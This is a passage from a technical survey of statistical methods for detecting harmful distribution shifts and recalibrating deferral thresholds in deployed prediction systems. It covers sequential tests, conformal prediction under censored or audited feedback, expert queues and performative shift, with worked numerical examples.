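Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two overlapping classes, using a classifier that was optimal when 25% of cases belonged to the first class. Its error rate was 12.7% at that share and would be 26% at a share of 75%. If a rise of up to five percentage points in the error rate is tolerated, the shift becomes harmful at a share of about 44%. They tried 20 shares between 10% and 90%, with 250 runs for each share and up to 2,000 new cases per run. Tests based on bounds that take the variance of the errors into account detected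 harmful shifts more often and earlier than a test based on Hoeffding's inequality.

They also tested image classifiers. For handwritten digits, they set a tolerance of ten percentage points and corrupted the images by blurring them, adding zigzag lines or moving the digit. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it affects human readers least. For photographs, they monitored prediction sets calibrated to miss the true answer at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered the alarm. Sets calibrated to a 5% target were larger, and fog reduced their coverage less.

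Uncertainty about the original error rate makes the test less sensitive. In the simulation, the upper bound estimated from 1,000 labelled cases was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed rate, so the effective tolerance was 7.5 points instead of 5. An operator who knows what error rate is acceptable can avoid this by testing against a fixed limit such as 15%.

### Changes that come late

The average error rate since deployment reacts slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labelled outcomes and 20% from then on, the average reaches 15% only after another 1,000 outcomes, and the test needs more evidence after that. A betting test has the same weakness, because the gambler's account shrinks while the system works well and must recover before the test can trigger an alarm.

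The remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. For the gambler's account, a shortcut called CUSUM has a similar effect by topping the account up to 1 whenever it falls below that. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the probability of ever raising one. If the alarm sounds at 1,000 times the stake, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 outcomes.

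Shekhar and Ramdas explain that fast detection requires accepting occasional false alarms. They first analyse a test that will probably never raise a false alarm, but it takes longer to detect a change that occurs later. Their preferred method runs one confidence sequence forward from the start and another backward from the present, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap.

### How many decisions pass before an alarm

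Suppose the error rate has risen to 20%, the limit is 15% and the operator wants 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single check needs ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600, labelled outcomes to reduce the margin of error to the five-point gap. If the operator labels a random 2% of decisions, collecting them takes about 30,000 decisions. About 6,000 of those will be wrong, which is 1,500 more than the limit allows.

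| Test | Labelled outcomes | Decisions at 2% labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound, one check | 600 | 30,000 |
| Confidence sequence, continuous checks | 1,570 | 78,500 |
| Betting test started at the change, 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | about 350 | about 17,500 |
| CUSUM, at least 1,000 outcomes per false alarm on average | fewer than 800 | fewer than 40,000 |

The first two figures are the points at which the margin equals the gap. The observed rate is about as likely to be above 20% as below it, so the Hoeffding test raises an alarm at 600 outcomes only about half the time. It needs about 1,200 outcomes for a 90% chance of raising an alarm.

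The figures for the betting tests are averages and assume that the gambler's bets suit an error rate of exactly 20%. An operator who does not know the new rate can divide the money among several betting strategies, though this makes the delay somewhat longer. The betting tests need fewer outcomes because they use the exact probabilities of errors and successes, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance.

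Setting the limit at 17.5% to allow for uncertainty in the original error rate halves the gap, so the Hoeffding test needs four times as many labels for detection.

### Getting more evidence from few labels

The operator can shorten the delay by labelling more cases when something looks wrong. Cao analyses a rule that labels every case for a while, then pauses if the errors look normal and keeps labelling if they do not. In the CUSUM example, gathering enough evidence takes on the order of 800 decisions if people label every one, compared with up to 40,000 if they label a constant 2%.

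Cao proves that a rule that uses only past labels must also wait for its next label, which adds a delay of about 50 decisions in the worst case at a 2% labelling budget. If a harmful shift also changes the inputs, that change can trigger the extra labelling without this wait. But the alarm must still be based on labelled outcomes, because a change in inputs may be benign. The budget holds only while the inputs resemble the original data. In Cao's experiments, benign input shifts triggered labelling for almost every decision.

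Another way to save labels is to let a second model judge the unlabelled decisions and use the labelled ones to correct its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the current error rate as

judge's error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − judge's error rate on labelled cases).

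Suppose the error rate estimated by the judge is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 14% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 20%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the judge is inaccurate, so the false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about the judge's quality. Zhang and colleagues apply the method to language models, with another language model as the judge.

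How much this saves depends on how often the judge is right. If the judge is wrong about 5% of answers and there are plenty of unlabelled cases, the variance of the correction is at most 0.05, compared with 0.16 for a plain error count at a 20% error rate. About a third as many labels then give the same precision. Detection time falls by less because the confidence sequence has to allow for the estimate's wider possible range.

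### Detection without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) detect harmful shifts without using labels after deployment. They train a second model to predict the size of the main model's error on each input. They then use labelled data from before deployment to set a cut-off, and any input whose predicted error exceeds it counts as a suspected high error. After deployment, the test tracks the share of suspected high errors with a confidence sequence.

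Without labels, the guarantee on false alarms depends on the assumption that cases wrongly flagged as having high errors are no more common, on average since deployment, than they were in the original data. Suppose 20% of the original cases were flagged, and 4% of all cases were flagged by mistake. If the flagged share rises to 30%, the assumption implies that at least 26% of cases now have high errors. Checking whether the additional flagged cases are also mistakes would require labels.

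The assumption protects only against false alarms. If a new tax rule changes the correct answers but not the questions, the suspected share does not change and the test does not raise an alarm.

On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Feeding the predicted errors directly into the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas did worse, detecting 67% of those shifts, with 41% of alarms false. The shifts favoured the approach because Amoukou and colleagues created them by removing certain groups from the training data and then bringing them back, which gave the second model identifiable weak spots to learn.

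On US census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. It can therefore give a useful early warning that more labels are needed, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the system still works.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from conformal p-values. The p-value of a new case is the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its score, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of each other, so a gambler cannot expect to profit from betting on them. After a shift, some values become more common than others, and the gambler's account can grow.

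In this basic form, the test reacts to any departure from exchangeability. When Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a version of it on their simulated classes, the account balance was similar under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. The balance may even shrink again once the shifted data have become typical of what the test sees.

WATCH weights the scores by estimated likelihood ratios, as in weighted conformal prediction, to allow for mild changes in the inputs. A second martingale that looks only at the inputs decides when the weighting begins. From then on, a classifier keeps updating the ratios. The main account should grow only if the relation between input and answer has changed or the estimated ratios are wrong, which is likely when new inputs lie far outside the calibration data. Together, the two martingales suggest what has happened:

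| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | Stays low | Mild input shift | Keep reweighting |
| Grows | Raises an alarm | Severe input shift | Label cases of the new kind |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | Changed answers | Replace the old labels |

The second row also fits an input shift that comes with changed answers, so the operator should check some old labels before reusing them.

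In one test on medical spending data, the inputs changed after 500 cases, but coverage stayed at or above its 90% target. The unweighted martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted and narrowed its intervals. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for slight and moderate changes in brightness, but it did when 70% of the images had the strongest change.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases passed between a change in the answers and the alarm. They set the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1% for both methods and set the tolerance for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to zero.

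| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods used restarts and were set to average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. The delays were then 102 and 111 cases for medical spending, 156 and 154 for bicycle rentals, and 143 and 193 for superconductors. Much of the large gap in the table therefore probably arises because an average that starts at deployment reacts slowly.

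WATCH uses the rank of every score, whereas the other test records only whether the prediction set missed the true value. WATCH therefore gets more information from each case, but it may also raise an alarm when the scores have changed and the error rate has not. Its false-alarm guarantee likewise assumes that the estimated ratios are exact, so an alarm may mean only that the classifier estimated them badly.

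The central theorem in the first four versions of the paper lacked a condition, and Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem requires that, given the values of the earlier cases, a new case does not depend on their order. Independent cases satisfy this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

### DriftOCP

DriftOCP, the method proposed in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, combines detection and recalibration. It divides time into blocks of 3, 9, 27, 81 rounds and so on, and keeps the threshold fixed within each block. At the end of a block, it computes a new threshold from that block's scores alone.

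After every outcome, it also checks all windows that end in the current round and start within the current block. For a window of n rounds, it computes

|number of errors − αn|/√n

and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a limit in any window. Checking every starting point matters because a period with too many errors can cancel out an earlier one with too few. An alarm resets the block length to three. The old threshold stays in place for three more rounds, and the method then recalibrates on 3, 9, 27 and more new scores.

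The experiments used a limit of 4. With this limit and α = 0.1, an unbroken run of errors triggers an alarm after 20 rounds. The alarm takes about 100 rounds if the error rate rises to 50%, and about 1,600 if it rises to 20%. DriftOCP also reacts to too few errors, because the prediction sets are then larger than necessary.

The first thresholds after an alarm are unreliable. A threshold set at the highest of three new scores gives only 75% coverage on average, and the method uses such a threshold for the next nine rounds. Split conformal prediction would issue full sets until it had nine new scores, which is safer if the system can defer.

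With N abrupt changes in T rounds, DriftOCP's cumulative training-conditional error grows in proportion to √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. Three changes therefore roughly double the error compared with stable data. For gradual drift, the corresponding rate is √T + V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the total movement of the score distribution. No method that sets thresholds from past scores can achieve better rates in the worst case.

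These results require independent data and a score function trained on separate data. They also assume an alarm limit of 24√ln(4τ) for a block that starts in round τ, which is much higher than the limit used in the experiments. With the higher limit, no alarm could occur in the first 17,000 rounds even if every prediction set missed the true answer. The theorem therefore describes how the error grows over very long periods, and the evidence for the practical version comes from simulations.

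Those simulations ran for 10,000 rounds and covered separate cases: sudden increases in noise, gradual drift in the average or the noise, and no shift. ACI did well in each case with the right step size, but that step size differed from case to case. DriftOCP used the same settings throughout and performed about as well as the best version of ACI.

### What to do before and after an alarm

The operator can take precautions before the betting test raises an alarm. If the alarm is set at 20 times the stake, for example, the operator could label more cases and defer more often once the account reaches five times the stake. If the error rate is within the limit, the account has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching that lower level, and a false warning leads only to some extra labels and deferrals.

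After an alarm, the safest course is to defer every case to human reviewers until a new threshold is ready. If they record the correct answers, these cases become the new calibration set, which is representative of current traffic because every case gets a label. Collecting 100 labels then takes 100 decisions, compared with 5,000 if the system keeps running and the operator labels 2% of its decisions. If deferring everything is too expensive, the operator can use a stricter threshold in the meantime, but its error rate is unknown until enough new labels arrive.

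The cases that triggered the alarm are less suitable for calibration than later ones. Some may date from before the change, and using them would make the new threshold too permissive. The rest contain more errors than usual because the alarm depended on those errors, so using them would make the threshold too cautious. DriftOCP avoids both problems by using only scores that arrive after the alarm.

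If only the inputs have changed, the operator can still use old cases by reweighting them. If a vendor has replaced the model, the operator can rescore stored cases whose correct answers still hold, as after a planned update. The operator needs new labels only if the correct answers have changed.

The test also has to restart with the new threshold. If ten successive tests each have a 5% false-alarm probability, the probability of at least one false alarm can be as high as 50%. If each restart also uses the latest error rate as its baseline and allows another five percentage points, three successive harmful shifts could raise the accepted error rate by 15 points or more. A fixed limit on the error rate prevents this increase.

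### Alarm-triggered or continuous updating

Continuous updating reacts before there is enough evidence for an alarm. With a step size of 0.005, ACI removes half of a small excess in the error rate after about 140 outcomes, whereas DriftOCP needs about 1,600 to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. If 2% of decisions are labelled, these delays are about 7,000 and 80,000 decisions, although DriftOCP may correct part of the rise earlier, when a block ends. ACI also corrects changes too small to trigger any alarm, and its long-run guarantee holds for arbitrary data, at least for the rounds with labels.

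A threshold that changes only after an alarm stays fixed in stable periods, unlike ACI's, so people can review it. They can also investigate what caused each alarm. The investigation matters most when changing the threshold cannot fix the problem, such as when a model needs retraining because it has not learned a new tax rule.

ACI and a sequential test can run together, but because ACI keeps the error rate near its target, a test of the system's actual errors may not raise an alarm while the model deteriorates. The operator can instead record whether the original, fixed threshold would have produced an error in each labelled case, and run the test on those hypothetical errors. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) addresses the related case of a model that itself keeps adapting after deployment. There, too, an alarm can indicate that adaptation is no longer enough and that the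 operator should take the model offline and retrain it.

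## Learning from outcomes when deferral decides which ones are observed

ACI and sequential tests both depend on outcomes, but a system that defers usually gets outcomes for only some of its cases. Those cases are not a random sample, because the deferral threshold helps select them. This problem is called censored feedback. Medical statisticians have studied a version of it, verification bias, since the 1980s, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts. If only patients who already look ill receive the definitive test, the results give a biased estimate of how accurate a diagnosis is.

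### Three forms of censoring

| When the true answer becomes known | Example | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the system defers | A support system passes hard questions to staff, who record the correct answer. Nobody checks the questions it answers itself. | Whether the system's own answers are right |
| Only when the system acts | A bank's model approves some loans, and the bank later sees who repays. | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
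| Only when the prediction set contains it (semi-bandit feedback) | A search tool shows several documents. The user picks the right one or reports that it is missing. | Which document was right when the search failed |

The damage to ACI depends on whether the operator can still tell if a round was an error. The bank can, because an error means the system acted and was wrong, and the bank eventually sees all such cases. A deferral cannot be an error, so ACI can run unchanged, and its long-run limit on wrong actions holds for any data.

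The bank cannot learn whether it is being too strict. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) shows that its error bound for the rejected region depends only on records from before the cut-off came into force. If the bank has 100 old records of defaulters below the cut-off, it knows the distribution of their credit scores to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a million new loans above the cut-off would not narrow that margin. To narrow it, the bank would have to approve some applicants it would normally reject, and a few such approvals would not be enough, because the bound tightens only above a minimum level of exploration.

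Semi-bandit feedback also reveals every error, because the user reports each failed search, so only the support system's errors are hidden. Quantile tracking, the version of ACI that moves the score threshold directly, can run on this feedback alone.

### How naive updating fails

Suppose the support system uses ACI with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, and its software counts every round without a known error as a success. Every round then counts as a success, because deferred questions are successes by definition and answered ones have no labels. The level rises by 0.0005 per round, going from 0.1 to 1 in 1,800 rounds, whatever the true error rate. By then the system answers every question, so it receives no more labels.

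Skipping the unlabelled rounds only slows this down. The remaining rounds are all deferrals, and each of them still raises the level.

The operator might instead check whether the model would have been wrong on the deferred questions, which are the hard ones. If it would have been wrong on 40% of them, the level falls by an average of 0.0015 per deferral and drops below 0 after about 67 deferrals. The system then defers every question, which at least makes the labels representative. But if the model would be wrong on more than 10% of all questions, the level keeps falling and the system never answers again.

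User complaints cannot replace labels. If users report one wrong answer in ten, the recorded error rate averages at most 10% even when every answer is wrong, so ACI with an error target of 10% or more will not become more cautious over time.

### Random audits

The remedy is to have a human check some of the answered cases, chosen at random with known probabilities, and to weight each result by the inverse of the probability that its case was chosen. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

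Suppose the system has answered 900 routine and 100 rare cases, with error rates of 5% and 55%. The operator audits 2% of the routine answers and 20% of the rare ones. On average, the audits give these results:

| | Wrong answers | Audits | Errors found | Weight | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 45 | 18 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
| Rare | 55 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 11.9 | | 100 |

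Without weights, the estimated error rate would be 11.9/38, or 31%. With weights, the estimate is right on average but varies a lot. A wrong answer with audit probability p adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total number of errors. This contribution is 49 for a routine case and 4 for a rare one. The variance is therefore 45 × 49 + 55 × 4 = 2,425, and the standard deviation is about 49 errors. The estimated error rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

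Auditing rare cases ten times as often has gained almost nothing. Spreading the same 38 audits evenly would give a standard deviation of 50, and audit probabilities of about 3% and 10% would reduce it to 44. Concentrating audits on suspicious cases makes the estimate less precise if it leaves the remaining cases with very large weights.

### ACI with audits

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, build these weights into ACI. If the operator sees the outcome of round t, which had probability p(t), the update is

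α(t+1) = α(t) + (γ/p(t)) × (α − err(t)).

Otherwise the level stays where it is. For the support system, p(t) is 1 for deferrals and equals the audit probability for answers.

With 5% audits and γ = 0.005, an audited success raises the level by 0.01 and an audited error lowers it by 0.09. The level then fluctuates as much as it would under ordinary ACI with a step size of 0.1. To make it as steady as it was with full feedback, the operator has to cut γ to 0.00025. If the system answers nearly every case, closing half the gap after a small shift then takes about 2,800 rounds instead of 140, although both require 140 labels.

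The long-run guarantee holds only for the expected error rate, averaged over which labels arrive. Zhao and colleagues state their bound for the error rate that actually occurs, but their proof takes this average. The stronger statement cannot hold, because there is always some chance that no audit takes place and the threshold never moves. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) correctly bounds the expected error rate. Its bound depends on the smallest observation probability, so rarely observing one type of case weakens the guarantee for the whole stream.

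With full feedback and a step size of 0.005, the number of errors never exceeds the target by more than 21. With 5% audits, the random selection of cases adds a deviation that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, its standard deviation is about 130 errors, or 1.3 percentage points in the error rate.

There is no longer a limit on consecutive errors. Starting from a level of 0.1, ACI now defers everything only after two audited errors. If the system suddenly gets every answer wrong, it makes 40 errors on average before the second audited one, and more than 93 in one case out of 20. With full feedback, the limit was 23.

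Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on robots that learn from a human expert. The robot asks for help when its prediction interval is wide, and the expert also steps in at random 20% of the time. In a simulation, the expert began moving a cup to a different place. In that episode, the share of time under expert control rose from about 20% to 60% with the new method but stayed near 30% with a method based on disagreement between several models. The intervals still missed the expert's action up to 40% of the time just after the change and about 20% of the time later.

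Audits work only if the operator controls which cases are selected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* studies the diagnosis of heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, where the decision to test a patient depends partly on clinical information missing from the model's inputs, so the right weights cannot be computed from those inputs alone.

Auditing an answer takes the support team some staff time, but the bank can learn about rejected applicants only by lending to people it considers too risky. For many automated actions, nobody would accept such experiments.

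### Semi-bandit feedback with independent data

Quantile tracking controls the search tool's long-run error rate but guarantees little about any single round. An operator who wants a well-calibrated threshold in each round has to estimate the distribution of nonconformity scores, and the missing answers affect this estimate because they are exactly those with the highest scores.

Suppose the operator recalibrates repeatedly, each time using only the successful searches since the last recalibration. If coverage starts at 90%, the first new threshold covers 90% of the scores below the old one, or 81% of all scores. The next two recalibrations lower coverage to 73% and then 66%.

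Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, avoid this spiral with a threshold that starts at infinity and never rises:

1. If the set contains the true answer, record its score.
2. If the set misses it, record the current threshold instead.
3. Estimate the error rate at each lower threshold from all the records and add a safety margin of √(ln T/t), where T is the planned number of rounds.
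4. Move to the lowest threshold at which this sum is at most α, unless that would raise the threshold.

The substitute score in step 2 is good enough because the true score is above the threshold and later thresholds are no higher. The case therefore counts as a miss for all of them, whatever its exact score.

If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold is cautious enough in every round with probability at least 1 − 2/T. This is a much stronger guarantee than one about the long-run average. But the method starts slowly. With T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the safety margin exceeds 10 percentage points for about the first 920 rounds, and all sets are full during those rounds. After 10,000 rounds the margin is still three points, so the method's target error rate is 7%.

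None of these results holds under distribution shift. If a new model produces higher scores, coverage falls and the threshold cannot rise to restore it. The long-run guarantee of quantile tracking is more useful for search tools whose documents or users change.

Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, combine some of both properties with even less information. In their example, a ride-sharing platform decides which drivers to ask about a trip. It learns whether a driver accepted and what the requests cost, but not who else would have accepted. An ACI-style update sets a penalty for failure, and the platform picks the selection rule with the best estimated balance of cost and success. The success rate approaches its target on any data. If the data are independent, the average cost also approaches the lowest possible for that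 target.

### Semi-bandit feedback with arbitrary data

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) treats choosing from a finite list of thresholds as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown losses. The method picks thresholds at random, favoring those with low estimated losses. If the prediction set contains the true answer, the learner observes that answer's score and can calculate the loss of every threshold. After a miss, it learns only that all stricter thresholds would have missed too. The data may be arbitrary and may depend on the learner's earlier choices.

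The paper's central lemma bounds the excess error rate by the average regret plus a remainder. But the remainder, when written out, contains the excess error rate itself, so the lemma does not prove coverage.

Long-run coverage can be shown more directly from the loss function. At α = 0.1, a success has a loss of 0.19 and a miss a loss of 0.91, apart from a term for set size that becomes negligible over long runs. Always issuing the full set would give a loss of about 0.19 per round, so every miss adds 0.72 to the regret. If the average regret shrinks to zero, the error rate must as well. This ensures coverage of at least 90% in the long run, but the loss pushes coverage towards 100%, and the argument does not guarantee small sets. In the paper's experiments, the error rate stayed under control and set sizes were comparable to those of MVP with full feedback.

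### Buying labels with separate queries

A support system may have no audits, so that humans see only the cases they handle. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. In each round, its method, OCPQ, either issues a prediction set or queries the true answer, but never both, so it receives no feedback on whether the sets it issued contained the true answer.

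OCPQ queries in each round with probability T^(−1/3). A query reveals that round's reward for every threshold on a finite list. The reward is 0 if the threshold's set misses the true answer and otherwise lies between β and 1, with higher rewards for stricter thresholds and exactly β for the full set. Inverse-probability weights turn these rewards into unbiased scores. In rounds without a query, OCPQ draws a threshold at random, with high-scoring thresholds more likely to be drawn.

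Since the full set would earn β in every round, a method that does nearly as well as the best threshold must have coverage close to β. For a list of M thresholds, Skalse and colleagues prove that expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

even if each query counts as a miss. The rates are easy to check for 32 thresholds:

| Rounds | Query rate | Queries | Coverage deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
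| 10,000 | 4.6% | 464 | 22 points |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 2,154 | 10 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 4.7 points |

No value of β lets the method guarantee 90% coverage with 10,000 rounds, but β = 0.95 is just enough with a million. The guarantee holds for any data fixed in advance, but not for inputs that change in response to the threshold.

In practice, coverage is much higher than the bound. Skalse and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort prompts for a language model into one safe and 13 risky categories. They tested it on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade detection, which lowered its accuracy from 79% to 59%. With 64 thresholds and β = 0.75, coverage was 72%, while the theorem guarantees only 48%. The sets contained three of the 14 categories on average. ACI with a label in every round produced smaller sets for the same coverage, but OCPQ used only about 5% of the labels.

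OCPQ queries the human on random cases, whereas deferral usually sends the human the hard ones. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing queries adaptively cannot improve the worst-case rates, although it may help on data with a pattern.

### Online selective classification

In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021), a system chooses among N rules, each of which answers some inputs and abstains on others. The system sees the true answer only when it abstains. When the remaining rules disagree about an input, the system abstains with a small probability p and otherwise follows a rule that answers. When an abstention reveals that a rule was wrong, the system discards that rule.

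A faulty rule makes 1/p mistakes on average before one is observed. With ten rules and p = 1%, the system makes at most about 900 mistakes in expectation, however long it runs. Over a million rounds, it abstains at most about 10,000 times more than the best rule that never errs. Reducing p to 0.3% changes both bounds to about 3,000. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this trade-off. In general, T^μ mistakes over T rounds come with about T^(1−μ) extra abstentions. The result holds even if an adversary adapts the inputs to the system's behaviour.

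The method is unsuitable for a target error rate such as 10% because it uses a rule that never errs as its benchmark and eliminates any rule after a single known mistake. If the labels are noisy, every rule that answers regularly will eventually be eliminated, and the system will abstain on everything.

### Learning when abstentions hide the label

Other researchers study feedback like the bank's, where the system does not learn the answer when it abstains. In their model, a stream mixes ordinary cases from one distribution with cases an attacker has planted, and the system cannot tell which are which. Mistakes count against it on every case, but abstentions only on ordinary ones.

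*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that learning is possible here without knowing the distribution, with both kinds of error growing roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. A follow-up, *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), reduced this to √(dT), where d measures the complexity of the possible rules. For a million rounds and d = 10, this is about 3,200 instead of more than 30,000, ignoring constants.

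They also prove that even a method that sees every label can do better by at most a constant factor. Censoring has no larger effect because their method updates only after a mistake. It can make a mistake only when it answers, and answering reveals the label.

These rates assume that the attacker chooses the planted cases in advance and that one fixed rule labels every input correctly. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops both assumptions for many common types of rule. Over T rounds, abstentions on ordinary cases and mistakes beyond those of the best rule then each grow roughly as T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 for a million rounds.

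### Experts with a queue

Human reviewers take time, so every deferral makes the next case wait longer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) account for this delay in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. In their setup, a language model gives each answer one of K confidence levels, and the system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level. The system gets labels only for the cases it defers, and only once an expert reaches them in the queue.

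In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. An expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds. Including the expected wait, a deferral therefore carries a penalty of at least 0.31, so it can lower the expected penalty only when the model's accuracy is below 69%.

A system that relies on its running averages can get stuck on a wrong estimate. Suppose the true accuracy at some level is 60%, but the first label there shows a correct answer. The estimated accuracy is then 100%, so the system accepts every later answer at that level and gets no more labels to correct the estimate.

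Their method, KL-PBD, therefore uses a lower confidence bound on accuracy and defers while labels are scarce. For 100,000 rounds, the bound reaches 69% after 39 labels if every labelled answer is correct, after about 115 if the true accuracy is 90%, and after about 490 if it is 80%. The total extra loss compared with knowing all accuracies from the start grows as K log T when the accuracies are clearly separated from the cut-off, and as √(KT) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve much on either rate.

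The experiments used mathematics and medical questions and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers. On the mathematics questions, treating agreement as the true accuracy worked about as well as KL-PBD. On the medical questions, agreement predicted accuracy poorly. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the smaller of the two main models was right only 68% of the time. Treating agreement as the true accuracy on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much excess loss, relative to the optimal policy, as a less cautious variant of KL-PBD.

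The theory assumes that experts are always right and that accuracy at each level never changes. Once KL-PBD accepts a level's answers even when the queue is empty, it stops collecting labels at that level. If a vendor then replaces the model and answers at that level get worse, the system cannot detect the decline.

### How many labels the guarantees need

The table compares the methods that apply when only deferrals, audits or queries reveal the true answer, for a stream of a million cases.

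| Method | Data it allows | What it guarantees | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI with 5% audits | Any | Expected error rate close to α | Up to 50,000 audits, plus deferrals |
| OCPQ, 32 thresholds | Any, if fixed in advance | Expected coverage within 4.7 points of β | 10,000 queries |
| Selective classification, ten rules, p = 1% | Any | About 900 expected mistakes at most | Up to 10,000 more than the best error-free rule |
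| KL-PBD | Independent, with constant accuracy | Total cost close to the minimum | About 135 for a level with 90% accuracy, 580 for one with 80% |

KL-PBD needs so few labels because it assumes that accuracy never changes. An operator who expects drift can add random audits of the accepted answers. At an audit rate of 1%, a level that receives 1,000 cases a day yields ten labels a day. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the audits find about four errors a day instead of one.

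## When the threshold changes the inputs the system receives

Random audits show how often a system is wrong on the requests it receives under its current threshold. If the operator changes the threshold, people may start to send different requests. A change in the data caused by the deployed threshold is called performative shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it predicts is likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

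With censored feedback, the system would receive the same cases under any threshold, so more labels help. Under performative shift, the threshold affects which cases arrive, so even a complete set of labels from this month describes only the cases that arrived under this month's threshold.

A threshold can change the inputs a system receives. Users may rephrase a question after a refusal. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of deferring on each wording of a hard question, independently of the others. At the same threshold, it answers 20% of hard questions if users ask once and 49% (1 − 0.8³) if they try up to three wordings. Users may also bring harder tasks to a system that seldom defers, because they have come to rely on it.

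An agent can change its own inputs even if no user knows about the threshold. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that keeps a safety distance around a pedestrian's predicted path. The distance affects how the car drives, and the pedestrian reacts to the car. The recorded paths that justified the old distance are therefore weak evidence of how people will walk under a new one.

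### A loop between the threshold and hard requests

Suppose a support system never answers a routine request wrongly. Its deferral threshold u runs from 0 (defer everything) to 1 (answer everything), and it answers a hard request wrongly with probability u/2. If a share h of requests is hard, the error rate over all requests is hu/2. Staff grade every request, including the deferred ones, so there is no censoring. At the end of each month, the operator picks the threshold that would have produced a 10% error rate on that month's requests, which is 0.2/h, or 1 if 0.2/h exceeds 1.

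Users respond to the threshold in force, so that

h = 0.4 + b(u − 0.5),

where b measures how strongly they react. At u = 0.5, 40% of requests are hard, and recalibration gives 0.5 again. The table shows what happens if the first threshold is 0.6 instead.

| Month | Threshold, b = 0.4 | Error rate, b = 0.4 | Threshold, b = 1 | Error rate, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 13.2% | 0.60 | 15.0% |
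| 2 | 0.45 | 8.7% | 0.40 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 10.7% | 0.67 | 18.9% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 9.7% | 0.35 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 10.2% | 0.79 | 27.3% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 9.9% | 0.29 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 0.50 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 45.0% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 10.0% | 0.22 | 1.4% |

The threshold settles with the weaker reaction, but with the stronger one it ends up alternating between 1.00 and 0.22, with an average error rate of 23%. The operator makes no statistical mistake in either case, since each new threshold is exactly right for the data that produced it.

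Two slopes determine which of these happens. The first is b, the change in the hard share per unit of threshold. The second is the change in the recalibrated threshold per unit of hard share, which at h = 0.4 is −0.2/0.4², or −1.25. If the threshold is 0.01 too high, the hard share is 0.01b too high and the next threshold is 0.0125b too low. Each month therefore multiplies a small deviation by −1.25b. The deviation dies out if

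|slope of the users' reaction × slope of recalibration| < 1,

which here means b < 0.8.

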